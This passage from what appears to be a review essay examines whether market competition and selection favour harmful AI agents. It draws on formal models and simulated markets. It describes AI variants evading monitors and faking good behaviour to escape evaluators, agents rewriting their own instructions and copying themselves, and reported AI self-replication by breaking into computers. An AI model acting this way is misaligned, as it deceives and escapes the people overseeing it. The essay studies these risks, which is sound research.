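If agents got worse while *V* stayed at 120 and the fallback at 100, owners would go back to people once their losses passed 20. For the loss to climb from 5 to 60 and stay there, human-run firms have to become a poor option *and* bad agents have to spread. The argument for a large bound therefore needs only selection among firms, provided that *V* holds up, while the argument for a large actual loss needs selection among AI systems too. (Losses could also grow for reasons unrelated to selection, such as a supplier that exploits customers who can't leave.)

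Selection among firms can work against selection for bad agents. Market discipline closes firms with high agency loss, which removes their agents too. Being hard to remove helps an agent spread only while its firm survives. But market discipline may not remove Hendrycks's agent that breaks the law when it won't get caught, because that agent could serve its owner very well, and the harm it does to other people isn't agency loss.

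### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a conclusion much like Hendrycks's without premise 4. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. No AI has to seek power for this to happen, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

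Several of their mechanisms could make it harder to run a firm without AI. Like Hendrycks, they expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind. They add that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI systems. They also expect people to stop learning trades that AI seems likely to take over. The parts firm's owner might then be unable to find a trained purchasing manager years before AI agents can fully replace one.

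A rule that bound every firm could restore the option of running one without AI. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, such a rule would be harder to pass because companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay prosperous but lose their say over what the economy is for. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

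The step from people not being needed to people having no influence is open to criticism. If every AI agent faithfully served its owner, the people who own firms and computing power would still decide what the economy produced. Spending from wages would fall and spending from profits would rise. That society could be terribly unequal, but some people would still run it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI work will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, and that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. But an owner who can't tell what her agents are doing has an ordinary agency problem. Their account doesn't need AI that seeks power, but it does seem to need high agency loss for owners to lose control along with everyone else.

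It is also unclear how far institutions serve people only because they need those people's work. Rich countries support millions of pensioners who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. Voting is a form of deliberate steering, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken as well. They may be right, but they describe how this could happen without estimating how strong the mechanisms are.

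### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found his own argument so forceful. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked for a formal model of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics, and named two things it should include.

One of Cowen's objections is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He doubts that many people want ruthless assistants, since he doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires people. In terms of the Price equation, he expects the covariance between spread and harm to be negative, meaning that more harmful AIs would tend to spread less. Hendrycks discusses usefulness as a trait that helps an AI to spread, but he gives it no particular weight against harmful traits.

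Cowen also suggests that people can use contracts to give AIs good incentives. If an AI doesn't mind risk, its owner may get as good a result as she would from a perfectly faithful agent. For example, she could charge the agents' supplier a fixed 110 to run the parts firm and let it keep any value above that. The supplier would then bear any loss its agents caused. An AI that dislikes risk would do too little work, though still a fair amount. If AIs did nothing useful, people might stop investing in them.

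The fixed charge works only if somebody can pay it when things go badly and the agents are motivated by money. The last safeguard works only if owners have something better to switch to. Carlier and Davidson's remark that people would stop using AIs they could not hold to a contract depends on the same condition. Cowen's objection to the argument that selection favours bad agents is therefore strongest where selection among firms hasn't yet ruined that alternative.

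### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think this establishes very little. They point out that dogs meet the conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have many more puppies than others. For many breeds, though, people decided which dogs would reproduce and chose meek, obedient ones. A dog that bit people might leave no descendants. Natural selection in the minimal sense has thus produced the opposite of selfishness.

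Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal one to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is doing the selecting. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether the conditions for natural selection hold, but they argue that it greatly affects which traits win.

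Boudry and Friederich describe what lies between the two using an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the standard case, traits pass from parents to offspring with small random changes, and no one guides the result. AI is a marginal case in each of these respects, because developers borrow ideas from one another's products, make large changes on purpose, and decide which systems to release. If AI systems ever began to copy themselves without human supervision, they would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed freely. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger.

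They also answer the suggestion that an intelligent AI would hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. An AI with that motive is already selfish, so its deceit can't explain how selfishness first evolved. That seems correct, but it is only partly reassuring, because training might accidentally produce a little selfishness and so give selection the variation it needs.

A harder problem for the domestication argument is that people can select only for traits they can see. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin on this: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". An owner can select agents that secure cheap parts and prompt deliveries because she sees both. But she can't select against an agent that quietly makes itself hard to replace unless she can detect this. So we should expect domestication to reduce mainly the agency losses that owners notice.

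Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competition might push people into breeding AIs that nobody wants. They reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers, and lax security before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although critics once predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

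These cases show that competition doesn't inevitably make a technology more dangerous, but they depended on strict regulation, courts that made firms pay, and customers who cared about safety. A crash is public, whereas few of the parts firm's customers would know or care how its agents treat its owner. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has so many uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. They note that breeders faced a similar problem for millennia without creating blind selection, though the results were sometimes harmful, as when potatoes turned poisonous.

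Boudry and Friederich argue against premise 4, but their argument barely affects premise 3. Perfectly docile agents would put human-run firms out of business at least as fast as selfish ones, since agents that do exactly what owners want are the most competitive kind. An owner could accept everything Boudry and Friederich write about domestication and still expect her fallback of running the firm without AI to become worthless, though she would have less reason to mind.

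### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, but reached a gloomier conclusion. They separate breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Ecosystem conditions reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. In Tierra, a simulated world described in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites evolve among them.

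Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with animals gives false reassurance. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, by their colleagues at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred cows and maize for traits that did not affect how well farmers could control them, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. Imperfect control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and his co-authors therefore want central and complete human control over how AI systems reproduce.

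Boudry replied that ability doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players and are no harder to control than they used to be. The example is somewhat weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, while the parts firm's agents can spend money and sign contracts.

Boudry's other reply matters more for markets. Müller and colleagues had objected that domestication presumes central control, whereas users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and modify AI systems and choose among them for their own reasons. They thought this looked more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answered that husbandry has usually worked without central control too. Thousands of medieval farmers created crop varieties without a central plan, each keeping the seed they liked. He suggested that having many breeders with different tastes may even make it less likely that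 one dangerous type takes over. If some of them breed AIs to be addictive or to attack computers, he added, the harm comes from those people's intentions and not from blind evolution.

But medieval farmers didn't face the kind of pressure that owners of AI-run firms do. A farmer could keep a gentle, slightly lazy dog for years. Suppose agents that are easy to correct add 0.10 to the cost of each part. An owner who prefers them may then be undercut by rivals whose agents are harder to correct. She can choose whichever agents she likes, but her choice may put her out of business. Selection among firms can thus become selection among AI systems, even though a person makes every choice. This is probably the best case for Hendrycks's fourth premise, and it holds only for traits that make agents both more profitable and harder to control.

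*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. It also argues that breeding AI can go wrong because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to test for. If an agent makes a ruinous mistake once in a million decisions, a test of 10,000 decisions has a 99% chance of missing it. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, breaking into other computers to do it. As Müller and his colleagues say, this is not yet evolution, but it removes one of the obstacles to it.

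Boudry's latest response, in *What Does AI Want?*, is that a moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works, whereas the future spread of a language model in use doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. That is plausible for a single conversation but less so for a product line, because owners renew contracts with suppliers whose agents seem to do good work, and suppliers build their next models on those that sold. Boudry could fairly call this domestication too, but it selects agents by how good their work appears, so deception could still spread.

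Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides differ less about policy than their tone suggests. He doubts that even feral AIs would be catastrophic, because parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. This might only partly reassure a firm's owner, since a parasite can take a good deal from a host without killing it, and can take more when the host has worse alternatives.

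### What a market of AI-run firms resembles

For firms, a market is already much like an ecosystem, because nobody decides which parts makers should exist. Customers who buy cheap parts unintentionally favour whatever way of running a firm makes parts cheap. Governments have some of a breeder's powers, since they can license, fine and close firms, but they seldom use them to choose between human-run and AI-run firms. Hendrycks's argument that competition could erode the option of running a firm without AI therefore doesn't depend on AI escaping human control, and the domestication argument doesn't answer it.

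In a market with human owners, many people select among AI systems, much as breeders select among dogs. AI companies choose which models to train and release, and firm owners choose which to use. Owners would keep that second choice even if they could no longer run a firm without AI. They could still pick the safest system, provided that a safe one is available and they can recognise it.

The market moves toward an ecosystem as owners hand that choice to the agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose five things to check in any system of AI agents:

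- whether agents can start new copies of themselves;
- whether their instructions, memories and tools persist;
- whether they can modify these;
- whether anything, such as rewards or market performance, favours some versions over others;
- whether they have access to outside resources.

An AI-run parts firm could meet all five conditions even if an AI company kept full control of the underlying model. The firm's agents might rewrite their own instructions, start copies of themselves to handle new customers and pass on their most useful memories. The versions that spread would be those that kept the firm solvent and kept themselves in use, and the owner might never have looked at any of them.

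Boudry and Friederich note that intelligent agents could direct their own development with foresight, so selection would still not be blind. This is true, but it would help the owner only if the agents chose their successors by her criteria. She would do better to keep the choice herself. Rana and Singh suggest that developers record where each version of an agent came from, and that agents should not be able to deploy themselves or acquire computing power without supervision. An owner could adopt similar rules for her firm, and reviewing once a year which versions to keep would probably cost far less than running the firm with people. However, like a breeder, she could select only for traits she can see.

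## Mathematical models of selection on AI behaviour and human independence

Cowen asked for a formal model of selection among AI systems, and there are now several. All of them assume that an AI system that uses resources to benefit people has less left for spreading itself, so helpful behaviour lasts only if something makes up for the loss. Depending on the model, this could be penalties, market prices, rescue after a failure or pressure from other AI systems. One model also covers whether people will keep the ability to manage without AI, which an owner needs for her human-run fallback to have any value.

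### How large a penalty has to be

Mohseni, whose bargaining model treated AI as a single party, also considers a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share *g* of its resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *t* of what it has. On average a misaligned variant keeps 1 − *qt*, while an aligned one keeps 1 − *g*. Misaligned variants therefore spread if

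*qt* < *g*,

which means that the average penalty is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up.

Suppose aligned variants give people a quarter of their resources, and monitors catch 60% of misaligned variants and take half of what each has. Misaligned variants then lose 30% on average, so they keep 70% of their resources while aligned variants keep 75%, and the misaligned variants slowly die out. If monitors catch only 40%, the average loss falls to 20%, so misaligned variants keep 80% and grow nearly 7% faster than aligned ones each round. Starting from 1% of the population, they reach half of it in about 71 rounds.

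Aligned variants are harder to protect the more they do for people. If they gave up only a tenth of their resources, catching slightly more than one in five misaligned variants would be enough to protect them.

Detection may also get worse as misaligned variants spread, for instance if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. In the example with 60% detection, this creates a tipping point at one sixth of the population, above which misaligned variants take over and below which they die out. A faulty update that made a fifth of all systems misaligned would therefore let them take over, even if the monitors had coped with every smaller problem before. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

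Any loss counts as a penalty here, including when a developer retires a model or a customer leaves. An owner who replaces bad agents helps enforce the condition for the whole market, and *q* depends partly on how closely owners monitor their agents.

### Why market prices may not be enough

Buyers could impose the penalty by paying less for bad systems. Ely and Szentes examine whether this would work in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In their model, machines run software that divides what they produce between new machines and goods for people. The software copies itself onto each new machine. People own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets, but they can't change the software.

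Suppose each machine produces 3 units before it wears out. An efficient machine makes one replacement and 2 units of goods. A copying error then creates a variant that makes 1.1 machines and 1.9 units of goods. If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay for copies of the variant. A firm that has one then gives it less electricity, and the variant dies out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the variant sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. It grows by 10% a round while it is rare, so after 24 rounds there are about ten times as many. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

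In the more realistic case, buyers see roughly how many machines each machine has made. Ely and Szentes find that even very precise information doesn't help unless it is perfect. A variant that makes slightly too many copies looks almost identical to an efficient machine, so its price barely falls. As the number of extra copies gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the growth advantage. For illustration, let the advantage equal the number of extra copies and the penalty equal 20 times that number squared. A variant with 0.1 extra copies has an advantage of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.2, so it dies out. One with 0.01 extra copies has an advantage of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.002, so it spreads.

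This is a serious problem for the idea that markets will weed out bad AI systems, but only if the software always comes from the previous machine. A company that kept a master copy and reinstalled it regularly would wipe out small errors before they could build up. An AI-run firm whose agents rewrite their instructions and pass them on would not have that protection unless somebody restored the originals.

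The collapse also requires that nobody can run production without the software. In the outcome where people consume nothing, machines and electricity are free, so a firm that could direct a machine by hand would pay nothing for its inputs and could sell goods nobody else was making. Ely and Szentes don't give firms this option once software controls production. If some firms had it, the human-run fallback would be worth most when AI production served people worst. The same is true in the parts industry when all AI-run firms suffer the same large agency loss.

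### Helping people as a form of insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a more hopeful mechanism. AI systems that share a model or a data centre can all fail at once, and they may then need people to restore them. If people give priority to restoring the systems that have helped them, helping works like insurance, because a system gives something up in ordinary times and is restored sooner after a disaster. Lo and Zhao work out when selection favours helping people in this way.

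In one model, a lineage is a group of AI systems that inherit the same behaviour. A fraction *f* of a lineage's systems help people, and each gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it would otherwise use to multiply. The rest are self-directed and use all their resources to multiply. In each AI generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a shared failure hits them all with probability *p*.

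In the simplest case, people restore only the systems that helped, and the lineage can't restore itself. A failure then cuts the lineage to a size proportional to *f*, and in an ordinary generation its growth is proportional to 1 − *cf*. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth, so selection maximises

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*).

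Selection favours a lineage in which the share of systems that help is *f* = *p*/*c*, where *p* is the chance of a failure and *c* is the fraction by which helping reduces a system's growth. If *p* is 2% and *c* is 10%, a fifth of the systems in that lineage help. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it.

People will make mistakes about which systems helped, and AI systems may be able to repair some of the damage themselves. Let *s* be the probability that people restore a system that helped, and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore one that didn't. Let *h* be the lineage's own capacity to restore its systems, as a fraction of what people can do. The helpful share becomes

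*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. With the same 2% and 10%, the formula gives these shares:

| Accuracy of human help, *s* | No self-restoration | *h* = 10% | *h* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours helpful AI systems only if people direct their help with more than about 85.5% accuracy, even when the systems can't restore themselves at all. Once *h* reaches about 20%, selection favours no helpful systems, even if people never make a mistake. AI systems can therefore lose the incentive to help while people still do most of the repairs. Beyond either threshold, people may still restore AI systems, but a lineage loses more by helping than it gains.

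Selection can push a lineage past the second threshold. Suppose helping people yields ten units of restoration for each unit of resources spent. Selection favours helping if spending on backups yields nine, but if it yields eleven, selection favours backups alone and the helpful share drops straight to zero. A growing AI population can have the same effect without better technology, because a fixed amount of human help is spread over more systems. If the number of systems doubles, *h* might rise from 10% to 20%, and the helpful share would fall from 10% to 0.4% even if people made no mistakes.

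People may also stop choosing carefully which AI systems to help. Checking which systems have helped takes effort, and people who never check may still benefit from helpful AI. If careful people gain nothing extra, selection among people eliminates them. If they do gain something, checking can last only if enough people already do it, because a few careful people have too little influence on how AI systems behave.

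Lo and Zhao also ask whether the helpful share would be large enough for the human population to survive alongside a growing AI population. They drew 400,000 sets of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration, and the share was large enough in 2.4% of them. Nobody has good data on the parameters, so this figure is not a forecast. It also assumes that people reward AI systems only after a failure. When people in the model also gave the systems they favoured 20% more resources in ordinary times, the figure rose to 36.4%. With 95% accuracy, a reward of about 11% in ordinary times is enough to make every system helpful if helping reduces a system's resources by 10%.

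Customers pay for good service, so the figures that leave out ordinary rewards probably understate how well helpful behaviour would survive in a market. Those figures are more relevant to benefits that customers can't see and so don't pay for, such as agents keeping it possible for an owner to replace them.

### AI agents that police each other

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses a game to study whether AI systems could enforce good behaviour among themselves. Half the farms in the game grow barley and half grow hops, and a barley farm and a hops farm have to trade to make beer. Each then sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in acquiring more farms, so farms that send more to humans expand more slowly. Humans have no control over the farms after the start, but each farm can read its partner's constitution, a short list of written principles, before deciding whether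 to trade.

Simple altruism fails because a farm that keeps its beer expands faster than one that shares it. Altruistic farms could counter this by refusing to trade with selfish ones, but that rule can disappear. While every farm shares, a farm that drops the rule loses nothing, since it has nobody to refuse. Once enough farms have dropped it, selfish farms can find partners. A further rule against trading with farms that lack the first rule can disappear in the same way. Chassang shows that any finite chain of such rules is vulnerable to this.

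A rule that requires partners to have the same rule closes the gap. If these norm enforcers send half their beer to humans, they can resist selfish farms as long as selfish farms make up less than a third of the population. Above a third, selfish farms have enough partners of their own to expand faster than norm enforcers. In a small population, rare random changes will eventually push selfish farms above a third. Reversing this is much harder, because norm enforcers start to grow only once they make up more than two thirds of farms. In a population of ten, norm enforcers would average only about 0.2% of farms in the long run, even if random changes in each direction were equally likely.

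Chassang's solution is pragmatic enforcement. Pragmatic farms share and refuse selfish partners only when there are enough pragmatic farms, and otherwise behave like selfish farms. Their numbers don't shrink when they are in the minority, so they can recover from a setback. If they wait for a large enough majority before sharing, and random changes are very rare, the population spends at least half its time with every farm pragmatic and sharing.

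Chassang then ran the game with 100 farms controlled by an OpenAI language model, gpt-6-luna. In each of 100 rounds, 40 farms closed, and farms that had invested more beer were more likely to win the replacements, which inherited their constitutions. The model also revised every constitution each round. The table gives averages over ten runs for each starting constitution, all of which told farms to return at least half their beer to humans. (The pragmatic version allowed 30% when a partner didn't share.)

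| Starting constitution | Beer sent to humans | Share of all beer | Total beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruism | 2,371 | 13.9% | 17,016 | 99% |
| Refuse partners who don't share | 3,412 | 21.6% | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcement | 3,472 | 26.7% | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 4,334 | 33.0% | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcement raised the share of beer that humans received but hardly changed the amount, because farms rejected so many trades. Pragmatic enforcement gave humans about 25% more beer than norm enforcement did. With ten runs of each, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Sharing declined under every constitution, and under the first three, humans received only about 6% of the beer over the last 20 rounds.

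Besides selection, rewriting of the farms' principles contributed to this decline. Each round, every farm had a one in four chance that the model would rewrite one of the farm's principles from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. Rewriting can much more easily remove a rule about sharing than recreate it. Duties to humans often became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best. The simulation is therefore better evidence that repeated revision for performance erodes written principles than that selection alone removes them.

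Agents that run parts suppliers could in principle refuse to deal with agents that cheat their owners. But the first owner whose agents refused would lose sales, and few firms would let a trading partner read their agents' full instructions. Chassang points out that this enforcement needs many separate producers, so it couldn't work if one company made everything.

### When people choose which systems run

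Today, people decide which AI systems to train, buy and switch off. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) assumes that people keep this power after AI systems start designing their own successors, by deciding how much computing each system gets. A successor can differ completely from its parent, so a system's long-run success depends on how good its descendants are at designing further descendants, as well as on its own performance.

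Harris finds that the quality people select for need not improve over time. It does approach the highest level the systems can reach if it has an upper limit and every system has some fixed chance of producing an exact copy that goes on copying itself. This helps people only if they reward the right quality. If a system can get more computing power both by being useful and by deceiving its judges, selection increases both usefulness and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement.

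The models make quite different assumptions about who controls copying and what anyone can observe.

| Model | What determines copying | What others can observe | When helpful behaviour lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohseni | Resources a variant keeps after penalties | Monitors catch some misaligned variants | The average penalty exceeds the share given up |
| Ely and Szentes | Software copies itself, using electricity that people supply | Buyers see roughly how many copies a machine made | Only if buyers can read the software perfectly |
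| Lo and Zhao | Resources a system earns, plus human help | People see who helped, with errors | Human help is accurate and AI can't restore itself well, or ordinary rewards are large |
| Chassang | Beer a farm invests | Farms read each other's constitutions | Pragmatic enforcers hold a large majority |
| Harris | Computing that people allocate | People see test results or form a judgement | People reward real usefulness |

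Chassang's finding about simple altruism would reverse if people decided which farms could expand, because sending people beer would then help a farm grow. This resembles Boudry and Friederich's objection to Hendrycks, that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. Ely and Szentes's result is harder to avoid, because people in their model already choose what to buy and how much electricity to supply, and the self-promoting software still spreads. Mohseni's condition also holds, because its penalties include people's choices. Human choice therefore doesn't remove the results that depend on imperfect information.

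Stricter punishment doesn't always solve this. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping people slows a system's growth by 10%, faking good behaviour slows it by 15%, and escaping human control slows it by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten. If they cut growth by 30% for systems that seem self-directed, honest helpers grow fastest. If they cut it by 90%, systems that fake good behaviour grow fastest, because evaluators sometimes punish honest helpers by mistake but never catch the fakes. Honest helpers grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Similarly, an owner who dismissed her agents over every suspected mistake might end up with agents that were good at hiding mistakes.

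Good behaviour that people have enforced may also fade once they stop enforcing it. Suppose people then help all AI systems equally, and fully helpful systems leave 5% fewer successors per generation than self-directed ones. Over 50 AI generations, assumed here to equal one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems will typically fall to about 8% of its starting level.

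### Whether people keep the ability to work without AI

People can restrict AI systems only if they can manage without them. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao ask whether selection among people would preserve this ability. In their model, each person either stays capable of working independently or relies on AI. Independence reduces the number of offspring by a fraction *c*, because relying on AI is more productive in normal times. Each human generation also has a probability *p* of a failure in which only independent people have offspring.

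This is the insurance problem again, with people buying protection against AI failures. If *p* is the chance of a failure and *c* is the cost of independence, selection favours a share *p*/*c* of people staying independent, or everyone if *p* is larger than *c*. If independence costs 30% and the chance of a failure is 12%, two fifths of people stay independent. If the chance falls to 3%, only a tenth do. Selection never favours complete reliance on AI as long as failures are possible, but the independent share can become very small.

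Lo and Zhao then assume that the penalty people can impose on AI systems is proportional to the independent share. Suppose a fully independent population could cut a self-directed system's growth by 50%, and helping people reduces an AI system's growth by 20%. The penalty has to be more than 20%, so more than two fifths of people have to be independent, even if evaluators make no mistakes. If evaluators do make mistakes, the penalty has to be large enough to allow for them and small enough not to favour faking.

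Failures can happen in any AI generation, so the risk over a human lifetime depends on how many AI generations it spans. With a 1% chance of failure in each, 13 AI generations per human generation are enough to keep more than two fifths of people independent. With a 0.2% chance, it takes 64. Lo and Zhao estimate that there are currently between 25 and 120 AI generations per human generation. If there were 50, a 0.2% chance of failure in each would leave about 32% of people independent, too few to control AI in this example. Faster AI generations would help keep people independent because more failures would occur within each human generation, but they would also make helpful behaviour fade faster once control ends.

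More reliable AI thus leaves people less able to do without it. This can happen without anyone deciding to give up control and without AI systems evolving or misbehaving. Lo and Zhao compare the process to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The independent share would shrink in the same way even if people had complete control over which systems ran, provided the systems seldom failed. Of all these results, this one therefore bears most directly on the human-run fallback.

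The appendix is easier to apply to firms than to families, since human generations are slow and AI is changing quickly. Suppose the parts firm has many branches, some run by people and the rest by AI. A human-run branch brings in 30% less to reinvest than an AI-run one, and each year there is a 3% chance of a failure that closes every AI-run branch. The firm then grows fastest in the long run if people run a tenth of its branches. If the risk drops to 1%, the best share is about 3%. The firm still has a fallback, but after a failure it would have to rebuild from about one branch in thirty.

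Competition could push the share of human-run branches even lower. A rival with none would grow about 3% faster each year than a firm that kept a tenth of its branches human-run. There is a 74% chance of ten years without a failure, and by then the rival would be 36% larger. If its size let it undercut the other firm, that firm might close before a failure in which its human-run branches would have helped. But firms that survived a failure could charge high prices while their rivals were unable to operate, which would make human-run branches more valuable. Lo and Zhao's appendix includes neither effect.

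Ordinary agency loss can also keep people in work, even though it isn't a failure in the model's sense. If agents waste 20% of what each AI-run branch would bring in, human-run branches are at a much smaller disadvantage, and with a 3% risk of failure their best share rises from 10% to 24%. If agents waste more than 30%, it is best for people to run every branch. As with the owner's limit on tolerated loss, large losses make human work worthwhile again, but only if the losses slow the firm's growth.

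Lo and Zhao conclude that institutions may have to preserve more independence than selection would. In the example where 32% of people stay independent and control requires more than 40%, a subsidy covering a quarter of the cost of independence would raise the share to about 42%. A regulator could instead order all firms to work without AI for short, unannounced periods, so that firms with no staff able to do so would lose money every time.

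## Experiments with competing AI agents and human producers

In theory, whether competition produces harmful AI agents depends on what buyers pay for and what they can see. Researchers have begun to test this by having language models compete in small simulated markets and, in one case, having an AI compete with people.

### Selection by bankruptcy

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI agents sell answers to arithmetic problems, such as subtracting one product of five-digit numbers from another. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new one. The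 model wrote the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of a survivor picked at random from the five most profitable.

In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, and agents could write any amount at no charge. In the other, there was no fine for wrong answers, but an agent paid 1 unit for each token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) it wrote. Nobody told the agents these rules or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory between rounds, so they couldn't plan to exploit the rules. Each run lasted 25 rounds, and the table gives averages over ten runs of each kind.

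| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The bankruptcy rule explains the collapse to 10%. An agent that earns 100 a round and spends 309 on tokens loses 209, so its starting balance of 1,000 runs out in the fifth round. An agent that writes 160 tokens loses only 60 a round and lasts until the seventeenth, and one that writes 100 or fewer never fails. Agents use most of their tokens to work out the answer, so those that skipped the working survived longer and left more copies. Late prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator".

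In the market where errors cost money, a right answer earns 100 and a wrong one loses 400, so an agent has to be right 80% of the time to break even. Three wrong answers in a row bankrupt a new agent. At the starting accuracy of 37%, the average loss is 215 a round, almost the same as in the other market. The first agents in the two markets therefore faced about equal pressure, but in opposite directions.

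Rewriting could have changed the prompts even without bankruptcies, for instance if the model tended to shorten whatever it rewrote. To test this, the researchers ran a third, neutral condition with no payments, replacing two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents. Accuracy and token use both drifted upward, but with ten runs, the increases could be due to chance. A bias in the rewriting therefore can't account for the fall to 10%. It may account for some of the rise to 94%, although accuracy still ended higher with fines than without payments. The rise in token use under fines could be due to rewriting alone.

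This is the clearest demonstration so far that a market can lead AI agents to do bad work even when they aren't trying to do anything bad. Customers bore the harm, because they paid 100 for answers that were usually wrong. The fall in accuracy was not agency loss, since the agents that calculated silently served their owners better. An owner who lost 209 a round with a careful agent would lose only 60 with a typical agent from late in the experiment.

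Customers who checked the answers could have reversed the result. If they had paid 500 for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, with tokens still costing 1 each, an agent with the accuracy and token use of the late agents in the first market would have earned 27 a round on average, while one like the late agents in the second would have lost 110. Pilgrim and colleagues also think poor agents are less likely to succeed where buyers check the work, but they note that buyers often can't or don't check it.

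If buyers don't check quality or can't see the difference, cheap, careless AI agents could ruin a human-run firm even if its work were much better. The human-run firm has higher costs because its staff take the time to get the answer right, but it sells at the same price. The option of falling back on human-run firms can therefore lose its value even if AI agents are not as good as people.

The experiment also complicates the comparison between AI and dogs. Boudry and Friederich argue that people who choose which AI systems to copy will tend to get the traits they want. Nobody in this market chose wrong answers, but they came with low costs because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. The correlation between token use and accuracy across 1,751 agents was 0.82. The researchers already knew about this link and picked the task because of it, but an owner who selects agents for low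 cost may not know what else she is selecting.

### Simulated businesses

The agents in the arithmetic experiment never dealt with one another. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance platform where agents competed directly. In each round, an agent either bid for jobs or gave up the chance to earn in order to train in a skill. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less. When pay depended on the quality of the work, they trained more. As in the arithmetic experiment, quality suffered when the market rewarded only cheapness.

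In one set of runs, eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for jobs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the market, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. A human-run firm that needed 80% of the budget to cover its wages would have lost most of those jobs, unless clients had paid extra for its reputation.

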